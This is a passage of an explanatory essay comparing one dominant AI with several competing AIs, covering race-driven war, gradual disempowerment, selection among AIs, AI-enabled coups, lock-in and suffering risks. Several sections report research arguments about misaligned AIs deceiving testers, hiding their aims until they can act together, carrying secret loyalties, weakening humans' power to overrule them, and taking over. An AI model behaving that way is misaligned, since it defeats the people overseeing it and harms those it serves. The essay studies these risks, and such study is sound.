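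War could also break out even if a good arrangement existed. Leaders might misunderstand the new technology, hold out for terms they wrongly thought were fair, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is probably easier to prevent these failures than to remove the underlying instability, and suggests early agreements to share power as well as wealth. Some leaders might not accept a share of the benefits if it left them with no say.

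Even someone with no idea whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely has reason to worry. Suppose the risk is now 0.1% a year, and AI is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The expected risk is then about 0.5% a year, five times the present risk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, and China knows it, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It might judge a limited attack on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish.

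Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of such a war, and they find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing to build it, so the leader would have no need to hurry.
- It might hide how far it had got. But its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal.
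- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. But then they would be so close behind that the leader would have no time to make its AI safe.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind in a race to build transformative AI regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players risked no real destruction. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would do the same. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially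 likely if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

Experts disagree about the odds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high extreme and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low one. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, infers from Burdette's work at RAND that explaining the technology to leaders could increase the danger if belief in powerful AI makes them more likely to attack. Cotton-Barratt still favours explaining it, because ignorance could also lead them into war.

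*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, all places already affected by war. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has called for the US government to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

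The leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think such a promise would be hard to believe, since the country making it would later be far more powerful and might have different leaders with different aims. But the promise may not need to be fully convincing to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. By this estimate, the rival has a 12.5% chance of losing its independence. If a war would certainly stop the American project and be a tenth as bad as losing independence, attacking is the better choice for the rival. If a promise reduced the third probability from 50% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 2.5%, and waiting would be better.

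The leader and its rivals could instead agree not to build superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modelling the United States and China as players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is more achievable, because even the winner of a race could lose its democracy or control of its AI. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. The result depends on how dangerous each government believes winning would be.

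The premise is weakest during this final approach to dominance, because the leader still has at least one rival. A takeoff lasting only days might be over before rivals could respond, but over several years they could see the leader pulling away and prepare an attack. Katzke and Futerman think this is one reason a gradual rise to dominance is less likely to succeed. If it does succeed after a war, the harm from that war counts as part of the unipolar case, even if the world is peaceful afterwards.

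### Could the winner split?

A dominant AI would probably run as a very large number of copies, and identical copies can have incompatible goals. Copies that are all trying to maximize the number of paperclips in the world share a goal, but if each copy is trying to control as many resources as possible itself, they are rivals.

Copies that start with compatible goals could also develop conflicting ones as they learn from different experiences. An AI that designs its own successor might fail to give it the same aims, just as the AI's developers might have failed to give it the aims they intended. With enough copies, even a rare error is likely to occur in at least one. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of developing a hostile aim in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

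However, that copy would be alone against 999,999 others. A serious conflict would require many copies to change in the same way, or one to take control of many others. The AI could guard against this by comparing its copies with a stored original or limiting what they can learn. Such checks would become much slower if the AI spread into space. A copy at the nearest star beyond the sun would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth.

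A state that won by using AI might be more likely to split. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as the country had over foreigners. This advantage would make a coup much easier, whether by a company, the head of the project or part of the security services. The struggle would probably be short if one group controlled all the AI. But if several groups each controlled their own copies, a civil war between them could be as dangerous as a war between states.

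The premise therefore holds fairly well for an AI whose copies share one goal and can check each other, but much less well for a divided government. Nobody has evidence of how unified a dominant AI would remain over centuries.

### Aliens and acausal conflict

A lone AI that expanded into space might meet the "grabby" aliens that Drescher mentioned. They could have the same reasons to fight as any two powers, and would know very little about each other beforehand. But nobody has detected an alien civilisation, and any meeting could be millions of years away. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a spacecraft at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach it.

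*Acausal* interaction could occur between two AIs so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. If one valued forests and the other valued libraries, each might devote some of its resources to what the other values, because it concludes that an AI that reasons in the same way will do likewise. In a hostile version, one AI might commit itself to creating something the other hates unless the other does what the first wants. The second AI would never receive this threat, but it might predict it and give in. If the second AI would ignore all such threats, the first would have no reason to make them.

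Conflict between AIs too far apart to interact is even more speculative than a war with aliens. It requires that suitable distant agents exist, that they can predict each other in enough detail, and that acting on those predictions is rational. Philosophers disagree about the last condition, since neither AI's choice can causally affect the other. Even if all three conditions hold, the AIs could cooperate rather than fight.

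If either kind of conflict is possible, having only one AI on Earth does not guarantee peace. But several AIs on Earth could face the same aliens and acausal threats. These possibilities may therefore add to the expected harm from both unipolar and multipolar outcomes, and they give little reason to prefer one to the other.

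## Is humanity safer among several AIs?

Having several AIs gives humanity more chances of a powerful ally. That helps if some AIs can turn out aligned when others don't, and if a few friendly ones are enough to protect people. But competition between AIs could push people aside without a war, even if most of the AIs start out friendly.

### A gamble on one AI or on many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how many AIs would survive and also ask which outcome people should want. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and will advocate for humanity. They tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with many AIs, because a "critical mass" of aligned ones could protect it even if most were misaligned.

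The conclusion depends on how large the critical mass of aligned AIs has to be. The table gives the chance of reaching it if each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share that must be aligned | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least half | 10% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

With ten AIs, the top row requires only one aligned AI. As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share settles close to 10%, so people are almost certainly safe if they need a smaller share than that to be aligned, and almost certainly unsafe if they need a larger one.

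If the AIs are either all friendly or all unfriendly, every figure in the table becomes 10%. That is much worse than independence when a few friendly AIs are enough, but much better when at least half must be friendly.

Whether the AIs' outcomes are independent depends on what the 10% means. It might mean that each training attempt has its own one-in-ten chance of success. Or it might mean that there is a 10% chance that anyone's methods work at all, in which case nearly all the AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. One reader of the draft took the second view and thought it unlikely that exactly one of ten AIs would be friendly. The answer could also be a mix of the two. If there is an 80% chance that all ten AIs succeed or fail together and a 20% chance that their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 21%.

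Better alignment can also reverse the comparison. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, but any misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe. The chance that every AI is aligned is then 90% with one AI but only about 35% with ten, if their alignment is independent. Someone optimistic about alignment but pessimistic about defence should therefore prefer a single AI.

Each AI may also be less likely to be aligned when there are several, because developers in a close race may take fewer precautions. If racing lowered each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent AIs is aligned would fall from 65% to 40%.

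### Would the AIs be alike?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AIs would probably resemble one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that model than to train their own. Those that did train their own would probably copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once AIs helped to design their successors, they could pass on their own aims, good or bad. Smaller developers who took bigger risks would come later, and their AIs would be too far behind to matter much.

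Hubinger thought it quite plausible that a slow takeoff would involve many organisations whose AIs were basically the same. Aligned and misaligned AIs would then rarely exist at the same time, so people couldn't rely on good AIs to protect them from bad ones. The AIs could also cooperate easily, which would make wars between them, and s-risks from failed bargaining, less likely. But misaligned AIs could cooperate against people just as easily. They might all behave well until they were strong enough to turn on people together, with no smaller betrayal beforehand as a warning.

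If Hubinger is right, the usual argument is about the wrong danger. Several similar AIs would be less likely to fight one another, but people would be about as likely to lose control as with one AI.

A reader replied that AIs with the same design could still differ in alignment, because companies fine-tune them (train them further) on different data for different jobs. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general AI mostly sets its task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Another reader asked whether somebody could fine-tune an aligned AI into a misaligned one. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on a downloadable model, so a population of AIs that are all aligned at first might not stay that way.

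Similar AIs might also fail to cooperate, since even identical copies are rivals if each wants resources for itself. Hubinger accepted that AIs working for different people would have some rivalries of this kind, but he expected these rivalries to be less dangerous than bargaining between aligned and misaligned AIs.

A misaligned AI also might not wait for the perfect moment to act. A less capable one might try to deceive people and get caught, and one whose developer was about to replace it might act early. Hubinger thought the second case less likely among similar AIs, because an AI loses little if its replacement has the same aims. The chance of an early warning therefore depends partly on whether AIs become good at deception before they become good at judging when it will work.

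Similar AIs are poor checks on one another. Suppose three AIs review every plan, and each misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous plans, but if they share the same blind spot, they miss 10%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that such a shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement. The people in charge would see three confident AIs agree and have no reason to look further.

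### How many friendly AIs are enough?

Even a small group of aligned AIs might have a lot of influence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity's position to that of small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose three groups of AIs hold 45%, 45% and 10% of all power, and any two can overrule the third. If the smallest group is aligned, each of the larger ones has a reason to seek its support, and it could ask them to keep people safe in return. But the two larger groups could make a deal with each other, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*. If the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the largest group wouldn't need anyone's support.

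People without aligned AIs on their side would have less to offer. Once AIs can run power stations and chip factories themselves, a coalition of misaligned AIs has little to gain from including humans.

Millidge, who thinks a world of many AIs is fairly likely, compares misaligned AIs to criminals. Every society has a fair number of criminals, but they rarely bring it down. Similarly, if defence is about as easy as attack and enough AIs are aligned, the aligned AIs could contain a rogue AI and eventually shut it down. If attack is much easier, a single rogue could do immense damage or take over. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, because an AI, unlike a criminal, could quickly make a huge number of copies of itself.

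Besides the danger from misaligned AIs, people could misuse obedient ones. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues that worlds with many AIs deserve more attention, accepts that spreading the technology could give many more groups the means to attack civilisation with engineered diseases or cyberattacks. If each of 100 groups had an independent 0.1% chance a year of launching such an attack, the chance of at least one within 20 years would be 86%. The post also suggests that a variety of organisations would test AIs more thoroughly than one could, and would be harder for an AI to deceive.

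Millidge's strongest point in favour of many AIs is that people could learn from failure. If the first powerful AI takes control of everything, its developers have to align it correctly the first time. If it is only one of many, a flaw in it matters less, because better AIs will soon overtake it. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have worked out how to align GPT-4 without having seen anything like it. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well only after several years of trial and error with earlier models.

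Suppose developers get four attempts, and their chance of success rises from 10% on the first to 20%, 30% and 40% as they learn. If they survive every failure, they have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure falls to 49%, still far better than the 10% chance from a single attempt. But this calculation assumes that people notice each failure, and that a flawed AI doesn't pass its aims on to the successor it helps to build.

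During a takeoff of several years, a project heading for sole control could learn from mistakes with its weaker AIs, so learning from mistakes also doesn't require several powers. But having several powers adds a chance to recover when a very powerful AI goes wrong, because the others may still be able to oppose it.

### Can people lose power without a war?

Rival AIs could endanger people even if nobody attacked anyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in a 2021 set of stories, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

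In the main story, several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Businesses that use it make decisions and close deals faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and can keep running without outside business. Critch calls this network the "production web".

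People are slow to object because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

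Critch retells the story with companies automating engineers before managers, or with banks keeping up instead of dropping out, and it ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's. Aligning or shutting down a single company's AI might likewise achieve little, because another company would take its place.

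A faster version ends with three automated organisations covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They avoid fighting by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. People die out even though the agreement holds. A peaceful settlement among AIs therefore does not guarantee human safety, which an argument focused on conflict leaves out.

Christiano objected that the stories seem to involve ordinary misalignment. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate, trade and invest as much as possible. But if oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for its shareholders as other companies worked to secure electricity for their machines. He also thought that AIs would sacrifice very little by looking after people, so those that did would not fall far behind.

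Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other spends 1% of its gains on people and so grows by 99% a year. It takes about 31 doublings to go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the sun's entire output. By then, the group that spends on people still has 86% as much as the other.

Critch replied that the larger disadvantage comes early and is a loss of speed. He imagines a company whose board regularly meets its AI chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law might forbid anyway. If the meetings doubled the time a company took to double its output, from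 one month to two, then after a year a company that kept them would have 1/64 the output of one that dropped them.

He also thinks it is dangerous to treat alignment as all or nothing. An AI that makes the right choice 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 right choices in a row. Small errors may not matter if people can correct them, but they could build up once the boards have stopped checking.

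### How might gradual disempowerment happen?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues broadened this argument in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved only gradually and no AI deliberately sought power. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, make decisions, create things and keep one another company. If machines do all of this better or more cheaply, that need disappears. People might still vote and sit on boards but have less and less effect on what happens.

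Individual choices could contribute to the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AIs whose work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. These teams could still outcompete people working alone if they are more efficient, and more of the economy would then operate in ways that people don't really want.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out an obvious weakness in the economic part of the argument: people who lost their wages could still own companies, land and other assets, which would bring in a large income. By default, only a small fraction of people would own much of this wealth, so everyone else would depend on tax-funded support or charity. Owning property also helps only as long as someone enforces property rights. If governments no longer needed their citizens' work or consent, they would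 have less reason to protect either the owners or those who relied on them.

Another critic expected that people with aligned and wise AIs would avoid the problem simply by asking them for advice. A sceptical reader joked that the AI would politely confirm that its user was losing power and that the government needed massive reform, then explain that it could not give advice on destabilising a government. The difficulty is real, because an AI can serve each user faithfully without helping all of them to change the system together. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AIs could help with this too, by finding people with compatible interests, negotiating agreements between them and making the agreements easier to enforce.

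Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, leave out resistance. People have organised against technologies they considered harmful in the past, and governments have changed course. Jedlička expects major upheaval from the mere belief that very advanced AI is coming, perhaps before the AI itself causes any. That makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely but serious social conflict more likely.

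Resistance would probably work better in a slow takeoff, but one reader of Critch's stories thought slowness would help much less against competition than against a single dangerous AI. Engineers who discover a fault in one AI can stop and correct it, whereas a company that discovers it is in a harmful race still has to keep up with its rivals. If takeoff is slow enough, competition might be the largest remaining danger.

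A single AI could also disempower people gradually. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competitors, an AI whose goal is people's welfare could find it rational to weaken their ability to overrule it. People might remain comfortable and formally in charge while becoming unable to change anything. Competition among several AIs is therefore an additional reason to expect gradual disempowerment, but the risk would remain without it.

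### Would selection favour AIs that take everything?

Competition could also change the AIs over time. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs that don't prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AIs began with good aims.

The LessWrong user Raemon worked through an optimistic case in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). In this scenario, the takeoff goes smoothly, most AIs are fairly kind, defences stop any AI that tries to seize control, and the Earth is a protected zone, but nobody fully solves alignment or sets up a permanent safeguard. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and that 80 is unrealistically long.

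The argument relies on a process like natural selection. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and at least one line of them will probably try to take as many resources as it can. Its descendants will tend to inherit this "grabbiness" and control a growing share of resources. While the solar system has plenty of unused material, others can be generous without losing much. Once everything has an owner, any AI that expands must take from someone else, and people on a protected Earth would hold valuable material that they could not defend. AIs might also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so many generations could pass in a single year.

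The 1% disadvantage from caring for people hardly mattered across 31 doublings, but it could matter after growth had stopped, because selection could continue for millions of generations. If AIs that devoted no resources to people gained an advantage of 0.1% a generation, they would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 9,200 generations.

Raemon accepts that sensible AIs might foresee this and agree to prevent it. They would have to act while those who cared about the result were still dominant, and they would need enough power to stop any grabby AI anywhere for as long as the danger lasted. Such an agreement would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Raemon therefore thinks lasting safety among many AIs requires them to create something that none of them can overrule.

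A reader pointed out an exception. People might lose the rest of the universe without going extinct if defenders could make a region of space impossible to conquer, or not worth the resources it would take. Raemon doubted that any defence would hold against an opponent with the resources of whole galaxies.

Millidge is more hopeful about competition. Plankton species compete fiercely for the same sunlight, but none has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising to exploit its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. The same effect, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*, could keep many kinds of AI in existence.

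He also argues that competition produced human values. Groups whose members help one another can defeat groups whose members don't. Friendship and kindness support cooperation, and anger motivates people to punish cheats. AIs that had to cooperate might develop similar values for the same reasons, particularly if they had roughly equal power, met repeatedly and remembered how others had behaved. They would also have learned about human values from human writing.

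Millidge says this argument might not hold if some AIs are far more powerful than others, or if they merge instead of cooperating. It might also fail if AIs can calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because they would then have no need for general rules such as "don't steal".

Even if AIs became kind and fair to one another, they might not treat people the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and a successful cheat gets 5. If cheating ends cooperation for good, and each player then gets 1 point a round, cheating gains nothing as long as there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. But if the victim is too weak to respond, the cheat can collect 5 points every round, and cheating is the better strategy however many rounds follow. A reader of Raemon's post compared people to *Homo erectus*, an earlier human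 species that died out while its smarter relatives, who cooperated very well among themselves, prospered.

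## What can go wrong when one actor wins?

A single winner has no rival to fight, but also none to correct its mistakes. If the winner is a misaligned AI, people could lose everything through one failure of alignment. If it is an AI that obeys a few people, those people might rule for as long as they liked. Either could cause vast suffering without any conflict. A single authority could also end arms races and control dangerous technology, though how much people would gain depends on what the authority wants.

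### Why is there only one attempt?

People can learn from an AI's failures only while they can still switch it off or retrain it. Once an AI can overrule everyone, they can no longer do either, so its developers must get its aims right before anyone has seen how it behaves with that much power.

Developers get some practice with weaker AIs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people would plausibly catch early systems lying, escaping from test environments or taking resources without permission. He calls these "warning shots", but doubts that they will be enough. A developer who penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. A more capable AI can also better predict which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers may carry on despite the warnings,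 much as emissions kept rising after scientists began to agree about climate change.

Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence of alignment as AIs get better at recognising what their testers want. Suppose half of all new AIs are aligned, every aligned AI passes the test, and a misaligned one fails 80% of the time. An AI that passes then has an 83% chance of being aligned. If more capable misaligned AIs fail only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% without a test.

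Outsiders can sometimes limit the damage when a powerful institution goes wrong. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom gives the example of a state with a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or inspire its people to reform it, and some people may emigrate. None of this can happen to a bad singleton, because there is no one outside it to help and nowhere else for people to go.

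### Can several AIs be just as dangerous?

Carlsmith thinks many AIs could disempower people as permanently as one could, because none of the six steps in his case for worrying about AI depends on how many AIs there are. In his argument, people become able to build AIs that can plan and gain power, they have strong incentives to do so, and aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Some of the misaligned AIs then seek power, they disempower nearly everyone, and this is an existential catastrophe. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of all six happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%.

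Carlsmith compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, who have very little power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. He would consider humanity's position tenuous if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power against people's wishes and also drove most scientific and economic growth, whether takeoff was fast or slow.

Having more AI developers can raise the risk because it is more likely that at least one will be overconfident or willing to gamble. It can also lower the risk because a misaligned AI may have more opponents to overcome.

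### What if the AI obeys a few people?

Solving the technical alignment problem would not prevent a small group from using an obedient AI to take power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country, and any of them can refuse. If a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 90% chance of going along with it, all 20 will do so only 12% of the time, compared with 81% for a plot that needs two.

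Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for all those people:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could make its AIs appear to obey the law while secretly serving that person. If those AIs helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and an army might later adopt them without knowing.
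- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading project could have sole use of AIs far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Exclusive access is the mechanism most closely tied to a long lead, because it matters most when nobody else has a comparable AI. Even in a world with several powers, a leader could seize a country using AIs that are openly or secretly loyal to them. The other powers might then oppose the new regime or take in its refugees. But if the country could outgrow or disarm everyone else, a national coup could become a global one.

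Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest audits for secret loyalties, shared access to the most capable systems, and rules against using AI for coups. Under these proposals, several people or institutions would have to cooperate before anyone could use the AI to take control, even if only one project had won the race.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt by people would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AIs with a great deal of power, and they couldn't easily ask other people to supervise those AIs.

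### Could the winner rule forever?

Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as a natural limit on how long any set of values or power structure lasts. Digital minds would not age. An institution could keep exact copies of its founders' minds, or of AIs that shared their aims, and consult them about every new problem. Forethought compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

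*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes what an institution would need to last. It could preserve its aims by storing many digital copies of them and correcting any errors. AIs could do all of its work, so it would not depend on people with aims of their own.

The AIs' aims might still drift as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could restart an unaltered copy whenever it faced an important decision, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. If 11 copies each have an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.03%. Voting is much less useful if one discovery changes all the copies in the same way. To prevent that, the institution could keep its AIs away from such discoveries, even if it had to stop all progress in philosophy.

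To last, an institution with unchallenged economic and military power would also have to prevent rebellion. It could make loyal AIs that greatly outnumbered everyone else. It could also watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, starting a rival institution or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution like this could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and eventually running out of usable resources.

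They argue mainly that such rule would be possible, not that anyone would choose it, and they assume people will have learned to align AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further, arguing that institutions enforced by AGI are fairly likely to arise within our lifetimes and last a very long time.

Permanence is not always bad, since the same methods could preserve a democracy. A world of many powers could also become permanent if independent groups spread through space in different directions and made global coordination impossible. But that world would leave room for different societies, whereas one small group that controlled everything could impose its mistakes on everybody.

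### Can a single winner cause an s-risk without a fight?

Drescher's argument focuses on s-risks from conflict, such as extortion, which requires someone to threaten. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several routes to s-risks that don't require anyone to threaten.

One risk is that the winner causes suffering as a by-product of getting work done. A superintelligence might build enormous numbers of simpler AIs to run its factories and spacecraft. Pain evolved in animals because it guides their behaviour, so giving these workers a capacity for pain might also be an efficient way to control them. People developed empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but a singleton would have no such strategic reason to care about its workers.

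Another danger is *mind crime*, in which an AI mistreats conscious beings inside computer simulations. It might simulate people to study their psychology and then delete them, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth with all the animal suffering that involved.

The number of suffering minds could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered terribly, that would be ten trillion, more than 80 times the number of people who have ever lived. But nobody knows what makes a mind able to suffer. An indifferent AI could easily create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident if simple programs can suffer, but it might create very few if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

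An AI with kind aims could also accept causing suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that wants to maximise happiness minus suffering and thinks that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might build spacecraft whose control systems suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

Extortion is the only one of Sotala and Gloor's four routes to mind crime that requires a rival, but they don't conclude that several powers are safer. Competition can also cause suffering without a war. If anxious minds worked harder than happy ones, competing companies might fill the world with anxious workers, and perhaps only an authority above them all could stop it.

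They also discuss Carl Shulman's argument about civilisations that create as much pleasure or pain as possible from each unit of energy. If these civilisations are even slightly more kind than cruel overall, they will create more pleasure than pain. An uncompassionate singleton could prevent anyone from creating that pleasure. But civilisations that are free to create pleasure can also threaten to create pain, so a world with several powers might contain more suffering than a world with one, but also much more happiness. Whether that world is better depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering, which is disputed.

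### Could almost-correct alignment be worse than none?

An AI that cares only about paperclips has little reason to create conscious minds except as tools. An AI with nearly human values might fill galaxies with such minds, and a small mistake could make their lives miserable. Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks on his website, Reducing Suffering, calls this outcome a "near miss".

In Tomasik's most extreme example, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI creates whatever people would hate most. He hopes this is unrealistic, and developers could guard against it by having separate teams check the AI's goal. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates beings with severe depression or anxiety. Each of them would suffer far less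 than the victims in the first example, because the AI would not be trying to hurt them.

Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss is lowest when developers either make no attempt to align an AI or succeed completely, and highest somewhere in between. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close developers already are to success. He also gives a simplified calculation, which assumes that the future will otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Removing all of that suffering would gain very little compared with how bad things could get. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of the goal's sign being reversed was greater than about one in a million.

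This calculation covers only one kind of error and leaves out everything else people value. Tomasik is unsure whether near misses carry more risk of suffering overall than AIs with completely alien aims. An AI that partly shared human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, while an indifferent one would have no aversion to causing them. His essay on near misses doesn't compare them with conflict between AIs, but he thinks they could happen without a singleton.

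Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by Yudkowsky that might help in either case. It is to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values. An AI whose goal had its sign reversed would then not aim for the worst outcomes, and a rival trying to extort an AI would have less to threaten it with.

### What if the winner is cruel?

Tobias Baumann, another s-risk researcher, divides s-risks by cause. As Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains, *incidental* s-risks are side effects of large projects, *agential* ones come from deliberate harm, and *natural* ones happen without anyone's intervention. Conflict between AIs isn't a separate category. An AI that carries out a threat causes agential suffering, but a dictator with no rivals who tortures prisoners does too.

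David Althaus and Baumann examined the second possibility in a 2020 essay on malevolent leaders. They worried about people who combine traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and cited Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples of the harm such leaders can do. Advanced AI could give a leader like this more power and let the regime last much longer. They also thought malevolent leaders would make international conflict more likely, so keeping them out of power could reduce the risk whether one actor wins or several do.

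A winner that isn't cruel could still allow suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives each living person a planet or galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. If only one person in a million used theirs to torture others, about 8,000 worlds would contain torture that nobody could stop. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes a more ordinary danger, that an AI could faithfully preserve the values people hold today, including their indifference to some kinds of suffering.

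### Would a singleton make the world safer?

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers can't. They might all want to stop an arms race, for example, but none may dare to stop first. A singleton could also prevent a race to use up the resources of space and restrain competition that made everyone's lives worse.

Bostrom (2019) makes a stronger case for global authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most have been harmless or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball and very probably suffer a catastrophe, unless they govern the world much more tightly. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes that Bostrom leaves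 open whether this is true.

Suppose somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city with ordinary materials. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, might want to use it whatever the punishment. Halving their number might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5 or 10%, because for many possible weapons half as many attackers would still be more than enough.

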